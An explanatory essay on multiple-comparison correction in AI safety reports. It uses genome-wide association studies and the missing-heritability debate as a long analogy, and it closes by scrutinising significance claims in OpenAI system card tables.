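# Multiple-comparison correction in frontier AI safety reports, and the small real gains it can hide

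## Many comparisons in one safety report: the basic problem

Multiple-comparison correction is a group of statistical methods for testing many differences at once. Some differences will look real by chance alone, so analysts usually require stronger evidence for each one. This keeps chance findings out, but it also makes small true differences harder to detect. AI developers face this trade-off whenever they release a new model, because the safety report compares the model with its predecessors on dozens or hundreds of tests.

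Such a report is usually called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers dangerous capabilities, responses to harmful requests, resistance to attackers, honesty, bias and many other topics, mostly with figures for several older models alongside. New cards appear every few months. Anthropic dated this one 1 September 2026, and by 11 November Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who regularly reviews system cards, was discussing the card for the next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

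### Why the results split into cells

One overall score would hide where a model had changed. On clearly harmful requests sent without standing instructions from a developer, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of that gap to one policy area, illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Anyone trying to fix the model needs this breakdown, and so does a customer who runs, for example, a drug-counselling service.

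Evaluators also separate results by benchmark (a standard set of test questions) because different benchmarks cover different risks. *HELM Safety*, a 2024 collection by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines five benchmarks. One, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of 100 plainly unsafe prompts. Another, XSTest, mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Docker process (a running program), to show which models refuse too much. A third, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), puts members of different social groups into the same short story and has the model say who did something wrong, so evaluators can break results down by group.

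Another reason to split results is that models can respond differently to different types of attack. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, first as written and then with an automated attack that appends seemingly meaningless text. The attack lowered scores by 25.9% on average, but by about 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testing with plain prompts alone would not have shown this difference.

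A cell is one comparison between two models on one benchmark, subgroup or attack type. The harmful requests in Anthropic's tests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), which makes 112 cells for a single pair of models. A matching set of benign requests, used to measure needless refusals, brings the total to 224. Comparing the new model with each of the four older ones in Anthropic's tables would give 896. Anthropic publishes overall rates for these two sets of requests rather than the full grid, but finding the source of a change requires comparing individual cells.

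Safety benchmarks are often poorly suited to such a search. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Benchmark developers often acknowledge uncertainty in a disclaimer, but they typically report results without confidence intervals, which would show how far chance could have moved a score. Most benchmarks also use a fixed set of prompts and don't document sources of randomness, which makes it hard to tell a real improvement from measurement noise.

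### The statistics of a single cell

This invented example uses Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages, but every other number is made up. Each of the 112 cells has 300 harmful prompts. The old model fails on 5% of them, meaning that it gives harmful help. The new model fails on 4%, because it handles 3% of the prompts safely where the old model failed, but fails on 2% that the old model handled safely. These are the true rates in every cell, meaning the averages over an unlimited supply of similar prompts. Results from actual samples of 300 will vary around them. The table shows a cell where the counts happen to match these rates exactly.

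| | New model safe | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 279 | 6 | 285 |
| Old model fails | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 288 | 12 | 300 |

The null hypothesis is the assumption an analyst tests, usually that nothing has changed. For a cell of Hindi prompts about illegal substances, the null hypothesis is that the old and new models have the same true failure rate on such prompts.

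The standard error measures how far chance in sampling typically moves a result from the true value. For the old model's failure rate it is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300) = 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points, so another 300 prompts could easily have given 4% or 6%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the paired difference when both models answer the same prompts. Each prompt scores +1 if only the old model fails on it, −1 if only the new model does, and 0 otherwise. The paired difference is the average of these scores, here 0.01, a gain of one point. Its standard error is √((0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01²) / 300) = 0.0129, or 1.29 points. Treating the two models as if they had answered separate prompts would give 1.69 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because models tend to fail on the same prompts, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction.

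The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were truly equal on that test. A one-point gain is 0.78 standard errors from zero. Equal models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 44% of the time, so the p-value is 0.44. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at or below a cut-off they fixed beforehand, usually 0.05. In this cell, that would take a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points.

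People often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found persistent errors even among people with advanced statistical training. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation starts by assuming that the models being compared are equal, so a p-value of 0.44 does not mean there is a 44% chance that they are. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the analysis is sound, including that nobody picked out the result because its p-value was small. This second assumption is more likely to fail in a document that might highlight a handful of results out of hundreds.

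A confidence interval expresses the same information as a range. The 95% interval contains the differences that a test at the 0.05 cut-off would not reject, and it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the cell in the table, it runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.5. The data are therefore consistent with a modest deterioration, no change, or a gain more than three times the true one. The "95%" means that, if the method's assumptions hold, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true difference.

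A false positive is a statistically significant result where no true difference exists. Suppose a developer tests one model twice under two names, with 300 new prompts each time, and the second set happens to be easier. If the model scores significantly better on the second test, that result is a false positive.

A false negative is the opposite error, in which the test misses a true difference. The cell in the table is an example, since the new model really is better there but the p-value is far above 0.05. It would be wrong to conclude from that p-value that nothing had changed, and Greenland and colleagues list this inference among the common misinterpretations. A large p-value shows only that the data would not be unusual if there were no difference, and the same data may fit many other hypotheses just as well.

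Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in harmful answers. In Miller's worked example, a difference of that size requires about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The number depends on how much scores vary between questions. Scores vary less when failures are rare, so a safety test with a low failure rate can use fewer questions. For a test of fixed length, the same calculation can be used to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test detects with a stated probability, usually 80%.

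### What happens across 112 cells

Suppose the two models were equal on every measure. Each test at the 0.05 cut-off would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, so 112 tests would produce 112 × 0.05 = 5.6 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹¹², or about 99.7%.

About half of these would look like gains and half like losses. The chance of at least one spurious gain is 94%, as is the chance of at least one spurious loss. A developer searching the grid for good news would almost always find some, perhaps in Korean prompts about weapons, and so would a critic searching for bad news. Neither finding would be likely to reappear with new prompts.

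The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses the term in this sense for AI evaluations. The "family" is the set of tests over which an analyst controls the error rate together. The 99.7% is the family-wise error rate of the 112 uncorrected tests, assuming the tests are independent.

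Real tests are rarely independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, testing all six pairs each time. The family-wise error rate was 19%, compared with about 26% for independent tests, because the pairs overlap and their errors tend to coincide. Something similar would happen in the 112-cell grid if the seven languages used translations of the same prompts. If a set of fraud prompts produced a false positive by chance in one language, it would be more likely to do so in others. False positives would therefore cluster, with more reports containing none and some containing a dozen. The average would remain 5.6, since it does not depend on how the tests are related.

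The simplest remedy is Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 112 cells, each one needs a p-value below 0.05 / 112, or about 0.00045, to be significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction reduced the rate from 19% to about 4%. The correction has to divide by the number of tests the analyst ran, which may be far larger than the number reported. Leaving out unreported comparisons is a common error, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models.

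The correction makes real differences harder to detect. A difference in one of the 112 cells must reach about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes a larger effect or a longer test. For a family of 40 comparisons between models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the correction requires 2.11 times as many prompts for the same power.

Mandujano Reyes also applied the method to real scores from six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Mandujano Reyes treats the other two differences as indistinguishable from noise, which fairly describes the evidence. But the p-values alone cannot show whether those differences were accidents of the sample or were real but too small to meet the stricter cut-off.

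In the invented example, the second possibility is true in all 112 cells. The new model is better in each one, and it gives on average 336 fewer harmful answers across the 33,600 prompts. Yet the difference in a typical cell, like the one in the table, is not statistically significant even without correction. If the new model were one percentage point worse in every cell, that would be just as hard to detect. A safety report therefore needs a way to avoid announcing chance gains without overlooking real ones.

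Geneticists have already faced this problem. Genome-wide association studies test millions of DNA variants, one at a time, for association with a trait, so geneticists had to set a very strict threshold to keep out chance findings. Many true effects were too small to pass it, and they had to find other ways to detect those effects.

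## What strict correction did in genetics

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, and people differ at millions of positions in it. Geneticists call each of these positions a variant. At a typical variant, some people have one letter and some have another. Everyone inherits two copies of the sequence, one from each parent, so a person can carry zero, one or two copies of a given letter at that position.

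In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers recruit many people, measure a trait such as height, and use a chip to read each person's DNA at several hundred thousand positions. For each variant, they test whether people with more copies of one letter are taller on average. If the trait is a disease, they compare how often patients and healthy people (the controls) carry the letter. Each variant gets a p-value, so a GWAS resembles the grid of 112 cells in the previous section, but with hundreds of thousands of cells or more.

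*Child Development and Molecular Genetics* describes GWAS as "hypothesis free", meaning that researchers do not have to guess in advance which genes matter. It dates one of the method's first successes to 2005, when a study of only 96 patients and 50 controls found a variant with a large effect on an eye disease. Most traits have no such variants, and research before GWAS shows the risk of looking for small effects with small samples and an ordinary cut-off.

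### Candidate genes

Until genotyping chips became affordable, geneticists could test only a few variants in each study, so they chose "candidate genes" that seemed likely to matter on biological grounds. For depression, an obvious choice was the serotonin transporter gene, because researchers believed serotonin was involved in the illness. Early studies reported promising associations at the usual 0.05 cut-off, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 literature search returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic association and depression. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with each other.

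Some researchers suggested that the genes mattered only in certain circumstances. In the early 2000s, one team reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with a short version of the serotonin transporter gene. The paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. The idea was reasonable, but it multiplied the possible tests, because researchers could combine any gene with any kind of stress and any measure of depression. A review of 103 studies of this type from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. In those studies, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

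In 2019, geneticists published a much larger test of these claims. They took 18 genes that had each been studied for depression at least ten times, and examined them in datasets of 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, most earlier work had focused on one variant. The team tested each of these variants against up to eight measures of depression, and ran 32 further tests on each to see whether its effect depended on experiences such as childhood abuse. They set the significance threshold beforehand at 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003, which corrected for the number of variants but not for the multiple tests of each one.

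More than 600 tests at that cut-off would produce about two false positives on average if none of the variants had any effect. The team found one significant result, for a variant that lowered scores for current symptoms by 1.7% per copy. None of the effects that supposedly depended on life experience met the cut-off. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

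Poor measurement is an unlikely explanation for the missing gene effects, although defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The team's simulations showed that even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been assigned at random, their data would almost certainly have revealed effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have a 50% chance of detecting. The same data also showed a clear effect of childhood abuse itself, which raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66.

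The real effects are far smaller than the early studies could detect. In a genome-wide association study of 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without, the strongest variant changed the odds of depression by only about 4% per copy. Detecting it with 80% power at the 0.05 cut-off would take about 34,100 people. A study of 345 people would have about a 6% chance of detecting it, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive for a variant with no effect. A significant result from such a study is almost no evidence of a true association, even if the researchers ran only one test.

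### How geneticists derived the strict thresholds

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of more than 50 British research groups, proposed a much stricter standard in 2007. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, explain its reasoning. The consortium started from the odds that a significant result is true:

odds that a significant result is true = prior odds × power / cut-off

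The prior odds are the odds, before anyone sees the data, that a given place in the genome is associated with the disease. The consortium supposed that the genome contains about a million independent regions, and that about ten of them contain a detectable gene for any one disease. That makes the prior odds roughly 1 to 100,000. It assumed power of one half and wanted ten true findings for every false one. Rearranging the formula gives the cut-off:

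cut-off = prior odds × power / desired odds = (1 / 100,000) × 0.5 / 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

With the ordinary cut-off of 0.05, the same assumptions would give 10,000 false findings for every true one. The prior odds are a rough guess, and the consortium accepted that they could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The odds that a result passing the strict cut-off is true would then lie between even and 100 to 1.

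The number of tests does not appear in this formula, and the consortium rejected the view that researchers should correct for it. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) illustrates why. Suppose a researcher picks one variant at random, tests it and gets a p-value of 0.05. With only one test, there is nothing to correct for, but it would still be absurd to announce a discovery, because there was almost no reason to expect an association at that position.

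The formula includes power, so a study with a tenth of the power needs a cut-off ten times stricter to get the same odds. The consortium observed that smaller studies often used looser cut-offs, when they should have used stricter ones.

Geneticists later adopted a threshold ten times stricter, 5 × 10⁻⁸, which they call genome-wide significance. This is the Bonferroni correction for a million tests, 0.05 divided by 1,000,000. Dudbridge and Gusnanto trace the threshold to an early proposal that assumed 100,000 genes with five variants in each, and a separate test for each of the two letters at every variant. The estimate of 100,000 genes soon became obsolete, but the threshold remained in use because better evidence led to nearly the same figure.

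That evidence came from a detailed study of ten regions of the genome. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so tests of them overlap, and the researchers estimated that testing each stretch of 500,000 letters was equivalent to running about 150 independent tests. Across a genome of three billion letters, that comes to 900,000 independent tests and a threshold of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

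Dudbridge and Gusnanto checked the figure differently. They took DNA data from 2,989 people in the consortium's control groups and split them at random into pretend patients and pretend controls 10,000 times. Any association in these sham studies had to be due to chance. They recorded the smallest p-values from each split and extrapolated from the variants on the chip to the whole genome. This gave a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, at which about 5% of sham studies would produce at least one false positive.

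The consortium's threshold controls the ratio of true to false results among the findings, while the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold limits the chance of any false positive in the whole study (the family-wise error rate).

### How well the findings replicated

The consortium compared 2,000 patients for each of seven common diseases with a shared group of 3,000 controls. Its standard tests found 21 associations that met its threshold, and Bayarri and colleagues report that later studies replicated virtually all of them. In 2008, Dudbridge and Gusnanto knew of no reported association that had passed the stricter threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and later proved false.

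Other things besides the threshold contributed to this success. Dudbridge and Gusnanto point out that the consortium followed up a region only if several variants in it showed evidence of association, which helped weed out laboratory errors. Large samples also helped, because they gave true effects a better chance of passing the threshold.

A true association can fail to replicate if the second study has too little power. The team that re-tested the candidate genes in 2019 also took 16 of the strongest depression variants from a GWAS and tested them in a separate sample. Only three passed the significance cut-off of 0.003, but the median power for these tests was just 14%, and the team calculated that between two and seven successes would be consistent with all 16 being real. The candidate genes' failure to replicate was much more damaging because those tests had close to 100% power to detect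 the effects that earlier researchers had claimed.

### What the threshold left undetected

The consortium's own data show that a strict threshold can exclude real associations. The data included several variants that earlier research had firmly linked to one of the seven diseases. Five of these had p-values between about 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.002, so anyone who treated every result above 5 × 10⁻⁷ as noise would have dismissed them. Two of the five were linked to type 2 diabetes, each with a p-value of 0.0013.

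For high blood pressure, no variant passed the threshold, although there were about as many weaker signals as for the other diseases. Across all seven diseases, another 58 regions had p-values between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. The consortium estimated that its study had 80% power to detect a common variant that raised disease risk by 50%, but only 43% power for one that raised it by 30%. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* notes that most of the new findings replicated, but many variants with smaller effects remained undetected.

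Geneticists saw more clearly how much they had missed when they added up the effects of the variants they had found. *Ubiquitous Polygenicity of Human Complex Traits* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reports that a GWAS with more than 100,000 people had identified 180 regions of the genome associated with height. Together, these explained about 10% of the variance, a measure of how much people differ, while family studies suggested that genetic differences accounted for about 80%. For body mass index, the 32 known regions explained about 1.5%, against an expected 40% to 60%.

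A trait's heritability is the share of its variance in a population that genetic differences account for. Researchers can estimate it without knowing any of the genes involved. Identical twins have essentially the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If the two kinds of twins share their environments to the same extent, any extra similarity between identical twins must come from their genes. *Genetics and educational attainment* (Cesarini and Visscher, 2017) illustrates the calculation with Swedish brothers. The correlation in height was 0.928 for identical twins and 0.521 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 2 × (0.928 − 0.521), or about 81%.

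Geneticists called the gap between heritability estimates and the variance explained by known variants "missing heritability". Plomin (2013), in *Missing heritability, polygenic scores, and gene–environment correlation*, describes it as a problem for all genomic research in the life sciences. The gap had several possible explanations.

One explanation for the missing heritability was that thousands of common variants had effects too small to pass the significance threshold. If so, much of it was already in the data, and larger samples would gradually reveal which variants were responsible.

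Another explanation was that the important variants were rare. Chips mostly read common variants, and rare ones are hard to detect even when researchers can read them. For example, a study of 6,000 patients and 6,000 controls might look for a variant that raises the odds of disease by 30%. Under ideal conditions, at a cut-off of 10⁻⁶, the study has 94% power to detect the variant if 10% of the copies in the population carry the risky letter, but only 3% power if 2% do.

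A third possibility was that family studies had overestimated heritability, in which case some of the missing heritability had never existed. Identical twins may have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins, and relatives share surroundings as well as genes. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that heritability estimates based on kinship include an unknown amount of environmental influence. Interactions between genes can also inflate twin estimates, because identical twins share whole combinations of variants that fraternal twins usually do not.

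### Evidence that many small effects were real

A GWAS can easily miss small effects. For a trait such as height, a variant's expected signal, in standard errors, is roughly √(Nq), where N is the number of people and q is the share of variance the variant explains. Passing the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold takes about 5.45 standard errors, so a variant has an even chance of detection if q is about 5.45² / N, or 30 / N.

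Suppose that 10,000 variants each explain 0.005% of the variance in height, so that together they explain half of it. In a study of 183,727 people, each variant would have less than a 1% chance of reaching genome-wide significance. The study would identify about 80 of them and miss the rest. Geneticists needed a way to detect the combined contribution of such variants without identifying each one.

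#### Estimates from the whole genome

Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010) developed such an estimate in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*. (A SNP, or single-nucleotide polymorphism, is a single-letter variant in DNA.) They used 294,831 variants from 3,925 people who were not closely related. Some pairs of unrelated people happen to have slightly more similar DNA than others. If common variants affect height, those pairs should also tend to be slightly more similar in height.

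The calculation starts by measuring genetic similarity between the two people in every possible pair, about 7.7 million pairs for 3,925 people, using all the variants at once. It then measures how similar the two people in each pair are in height, after adjusting for differences such as sex and age. Finally, it estimates how strongly similarity in height rises with genetic similarity. A steeper relationship means that the variants explain a larger share of the variance in height. In practice, researchers fit a single statistical model that uses the same information.

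The estimate was 45% of the variance in height, compared with about 10% explained by the 180 regions. It was imprecise, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 61%, but the whole interval was well above 10%. The method worked with fewer than 4,000 people because it estimated one total instead of testing 294,831 separate effects, so it did not have to pass a threshold designed for a million tests.

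The estimate might reflect something other than many small effects, such as hidden family relationships or a few important genes. Yang (2011) checked this with data from 11,586 people by dividing the estimate among the chromosomes, the separate pieces into which DNA is packaged. If thousands of relevant variants are scattered across the genome, longer chromosomes should contain more of them and explain more of the variance. Longer chromosomes did explain more, and the total for height was again about 45%.

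Height might have been an unusual trait, so Yang, Lee and colleagues applied the method to 49 traits, including blood pressure, cholesterol and lung function, in 7,170 Koreans. Together, all the common variants on the chip explained an average of 12.8% of the variance. In the same sample, an ordinary GWAS found significant variants for only 25 of the traits, and those variants explained an average of 1.5% of the variance in those traits. In a sample this size, a variant has to explain about 0.4% of the variance to have an even chance of detection, so the GWAS would have missed many smaller effects.

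The estimates for individual traits were rough, and for two traits related to insulin they were zero. Yang and colleagues point out that zeros are not surprising among 49 estimates with standard errors of about four percentage points. The correlation with chromosome length was also weak for single traits, but it rose to 0.78 when they averaged the results across traits. The evidence for many small effects is therefore more convincing for the traits as a group than for any one of them.

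#### Polygenic scores

A second kind of evidence comes from prediction. To calculate a person's polygenic score, researchers take many variants, multiply the person's number of copies of a letter at each one by the effect estimated in a GWAS, and add up the results. They then check how well the scores predict the trait in people who were not part of that GWAS, because a chance association in the first sample will not help predict the trait in new people.

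Adding variants that fall short of genome-wide significance to the score tests whether they have real effects. The score's predictions could improve if many of them do, even if nobody knows which ones, but would get worse if none do, because the added variants would contribute only noise.

The International Schizophrenia Consortium published an influential test of this kind in 2009. In its GWAS of about 3,300 patients and 3,600 controls, no single variant passed 5 × 10⁻⁸. The consortium then built scores from tens of thousands of variants, with p-value cut-offs as lenient as 0.5. In a separate sample, people with schizophrenia had higher scores on average than people without it. The difference was far too large to be plausibly due to chance, although the score explained only about 3% of the variation in who had the disease. Scores were also higher in people with bipolar disorder, but not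 in people with diseases such as diabetes and coronary artery disease. This makes it less likely that a general flaw in the data produced the result.

Cesarini and Visscher report that most later studies have found that scores predict best with a cut-off more lenient than genome-wide significance. A GWAS of years of education in about 405,000 people identified 162 significant variants, which together explained less than 1% of the variance. A score that also used weaker associations explained about 7%, so most of its predictive power came from variants that had not passed the threshold.

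Scores also improve as samples grow, because the estimated effects become more accurate. Cesarini and Visscher give an approximate formula for the share of variance that a score should explain in new people:

R² = h² / (1 + M / (N × h²))

Here, h² is the share that all the measured variants could explain if researchers knew their effects exactly, N is the number of people in the original GWAS, and M is about 70,000 for modern European populations. Cesarini and Visscher set h² at 15% so that the formula, with N at 405,000, would match the education study's 7%, so the agreement is not a separate test. With two million people, the predicted share rises to about 12%. The formula penalizes errors in the estimated effects but has no significance threshold.

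Cesarini and Visscher caution that such scores, when based on people of European ancestry, predict much less accurately in other populations. Differences in ancestry can also create misleading associations, so successful prediction does not by itself prove that the variants cause the trait.

#### Borderline results and larger samples

If a strict threshold excludes small true effects, some of them should pass it when more data become available. In 2012, Orestis Panagiotou and John Ioannidis examined associations that had narrowly missed genome-wide significance, with p-values between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Later data were available for 26 of them, and 19 (73%) reached significance when those data were included. A near miss was therefore a good reason to collect more data, but not enough to announce a finding. This result applies only to p-values just above the threshold, and a much larger proportion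 of associations with p-values around 0.01 would be false.

The growth of GWAS samples provided a broader test. The table shows how many significant variants researchers found for height at each sample size. The first four rows use figures from Cesarini and Visscher, and the last uses a 2022 study by an international consortium. The final column gives the share of variance a variant must explain to have an even chance of detection, based on the calculation above.

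| People in the GWAS | Significant variants for height | Share of variance needed for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15,821 | 12 | 0.19% |
| 30,968 | 27 | 0.096% |
| 183,727 | 180 | 0.016% |
| 253,288 | 697 | 0.012% |
| about 5.4 million | 12,111 | 0.0006% |

Other traits followed the same pattern. The first large GWAS of education, with 101,069 people, found a single significant variant in its main sample. A later one, with 293,723 people, found 74. Cesarini and Visscher attribute the meagre early results to small samples, though some scientists had taken them as a sign that GWAS was a flawed method.

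The 12,111 variants found in 2022 explained about 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, close to the 45% that Yang and colleagues had attributed to common variants in 2010 using data from fewer than 4,000 people. Geneticists needed more than a thousand times as many people to identify most of the variants responsible. The same variants explained only about 10% to 20% of the variance in other populations, partly because most participants in the 2022 study had European ancestry.

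The threshold accounted for about half of the missing heritability of height. In 2010, the known variants explained about 10% of the variance in height, while twin studies suggested a total of around 80%, a gap of 70 percentage points. Common variants as a whole explained about 45%, so those that had not passed the threshold made up about 35 points of the gap. Relaxing the correction could not have recovered the rest, because either the chips did not capture it or it was not there.

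### What is still missing

Cheaper DNA sequencing has since allowed researchers to look for the remainder among rare variants, where the less common letter makes up under 1% of copies. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete DNA sequences of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They estimated that 40 million variants together accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from family relationships, on average across 34 traits and diseases, leaving about 12% missing. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare ones 20.

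That figure depends on the estimate of heritability used for comparison. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* compares the results of Wainschtein and colleagues with two other recent analyses, one from Iceland and one using data from the genetic-testing company 23andMe. The three used different methods, but each put average heritability at about 30% across the traits it covered. Twin studies often give higher figures. If the lower estimates are right, part of the original gap disappeared because family studies had overestimated heritability, not because geneticists found more variants.

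*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both sides of the heritability debate have welcomed the new study as settling the question, but disagree about what the answer is. Averages across traits also hide large differences, and estimates for individual traits remain uncertain. The true size of heritability and the role of rare variants are still disputed, but the importance of common variants with very small effects is no longer in serious doubt.

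### Identifying variants and measuring their combined effect

Geneticists learned to distinguish the claim that a particular variant affects a trait from the claim that many variants together affect it, even if nobody can say which ones. The first claim needs strong evidence for each variant, as the failure of candidate-gene studies showed. The second can rest on a single estimate from all the variants, so much smaller samples may be enough.

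Evidence that a set of variants predicts a disease does not show which of them affect it. A polygenic score that includes every variant with a p-value below 0.5 will contain about half of the variants that have no effect. The score can still predict the disease, because the real effects add up while the errors partly cancel out, but publishing its variants as a list of disease genes would be a serious mistake. A lack of significant variants also does not show that genes are unimportant. The 2007 study found none for high blood pressure, which runs in families.

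Which claim matters depends on how people will use it. A company developing a drug needs to know which gene to target, and an AI developer repairing a model needs to know which policy area or language got worse. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is slightly safer across all 112 cells needs good evidence about the total, even if no single cell would pass a strict threshold.

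## How frontier safety reports present comparisons between models

To check a claim that a new model is safer, a reader needs the scores, the number of prompts behind each score, and a measure of how much each score could vary by chance. System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic report many scores but are much less consistent about including prompt counts and uncertainty, so readers often have to work out the missing figures themselves.

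### Two OpenAI cards with the same benchmarks

OpenAI tests new models on its Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations modelled on real use of its products. A model's score is the share of its responses that did not break OpenAI's content policies. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 as generally on par with GPT-5.2, "with statistically significant improvements on illicit non-violent activity and self-harm". The statement includes no p-values.

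OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) followed seven weeks later, with scores in nine categories.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | +0.8 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | −0.7 |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | −7.5 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | −7.5 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | −2.8 |
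| Violence | 0.831 | 0.846 | +1.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | −2.5 |

Six of the nine scores fell. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 "performs on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking" and added, "For most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." "For most categories" implies that at least one regression was significant, but OpenAI does not say which. The table has no sample sizes or confidence intervals. In its remark on significance, OpenAI does not name the test or the cut-off, or mention any correction for testing nine categories.

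In a footnote, OpenAI says it investigated the fall in the hate score and traced it to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, so GPT-5.5 may have changed how it handles them without becoming less safe. A significance test could not have revealed this, because the fault was in the grading. OpenAI does not give a corrected score for either model, so it is unclear how much of the 7.5-point fall would remain. The extremism score also fell by 7.5 points, but the table has no footnote explaining that fall.

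The April table also includes GPT-5.2, so readers can track the two improvements OpenAI singled out in March. The score for non-violent illicit behaviour rose from 0.993 with GPT-5.2 to 1.000 with GPT-5.4, then returned to 0.993 with GPT-5.5. The self-harm score rose from 0.961 to 0.987, then fell to 0.959. If a rise of 0.7 percentage points was significant in March, an equal fall on the same prompts should have been significant in April. These two categories may be the regressions OpenAI left unnamed, in which case GPT-5.5 lost both gains announced in the previous card. The scores or prompts may instead have changed between the two cards, since OpenAI retests its older models and warns that their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch.

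### How much depends on the number of prompts

Without the sample size, a reader cannot calculate a p-value for the difference in extremism scores. GPT-5.4 scored 1.000. If that means it failed no prompts, GPT-5.5 did worse on every prompt where the two models differed. If the models were equally reliable, each of those prompts would have been equally likely to favour either one. Three failures by GPT-5.5 would then give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, and each further failure would halve it.

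If every prompt counts once, a score of 0.925 takes at least 40 prompts, with three failures, but it could also come from a much longer test. The table shows four possibilities, with the ordinary cut-off and with a Bonferroni correction for nine categories, which lowers the cut-off to 0.0056.

| Prompts | Failures by GPT-5.5 | p-value | Significant at 0.05 | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
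| 40 | 3 | 0.25 | No | No |
| 80 | 6 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 120 | 9 | 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| 400 | 30 | 0.000000002 | Yes | Yes |

For this score, the missing sample size matters far more than the missing correction, because correction changes the result only if the test had between about 80 and 120 prompts. With fewer prompts, the fall is not significant even without correction, and with more, it remains significant after correction.

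Readers can sometimes estimate the sample size from a claim of significance. The rise from 0.993 to 1.000 passes the same coin-toss test only if GPT-5.2 failed on at least six prompts that GPT-5.4 handled safely. At a failure rate of 0.7%, six failures would take about 860 prompts. A cruder test that ignores the pairing would need about 550.

In the April table, GPT-5.4 scores 4.6 points lower than GPT-5.2 for violence (0.831 compared with 0.877). In a test of 860 prompts, a fall that large would be about 2.7 standard errors, well past the usual cut-off, yet the March verdict included only improvements. The violence test may have far fewer prompts than the others, or the scores may have been closer together in March. The number of prompts in each category would help to explain the discrepancy.

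### Different standards for gains and losses

OpenAI's cards mention statistical significance mostly when a score has fallen. In March, OpenAI wrote that small regressions on erotic content, in tests that combine text with images, "had low statistical significance", which leaves it unclear whether the regressions met the cut-off for significance. In April, it described minor regressions on the image tests as not statistically significant.

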